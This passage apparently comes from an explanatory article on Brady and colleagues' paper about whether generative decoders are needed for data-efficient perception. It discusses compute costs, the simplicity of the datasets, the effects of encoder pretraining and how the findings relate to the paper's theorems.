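Search is slow. One step takes about 215 milliseconds for 32 images, and Brady and colleagues give a figure of 750 steps, which comes to about 160 seconds, or five seconds per image. A training step for an encoder alone takes about 55 milliseconds on as many images, so the full search takes roughly 3,000 times as long. Replay is much faster, at about 170 milliseconds per step, or 43 minutes for all 15,000 steps. But the decoder has to be trained first, and training it alongside the encoder raises the time per step from 55 to 366 milliseconds.

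The images are also far simpler than photographs of kitchens or streets, a common limitation of grid datasets. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that strong occlusion can make a scene impossible to recover from its image, and that complicated shadows and reflections may not fit the assumed form. A decoder for real photographs would have to render occlusion, shadows and reflections accurately enough that its errors don't lead the search or the encoder to wrong results.

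Large-scale pretraining is another way to improve encoders. On the background test, encoders pretrained on ImageNet, such as the first version of DINO, did poorly on new combinations. Encoders such as DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP2, which were pretrained on much larger collections of images, did considerably better without search or replay. Brady and colleagues suggest that such pretraining gives the encoder a starting point from which training tends to reach solutions that also work on new combinations. But the encoders also differ in architecture and training method, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of scale. The larger collections may also contain some of the supposedly new combinations, such as particular animals in unusual places.

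These results fit the theory, which doesn't rule out a successful encoder. It shows that nobody can specify the required constraint without knowing what the unseen images look like, so success depends on what training happens to find. Training can find good solutions, as shown by CLIP's accuracy on pairs such as "straw bathtub" and the high accuracy of ordinary networks on grids with most combinations present. The paper appeared in December 2025 as *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*. The later version turns the title into a question, which is closer to what the theorems and experiments support.
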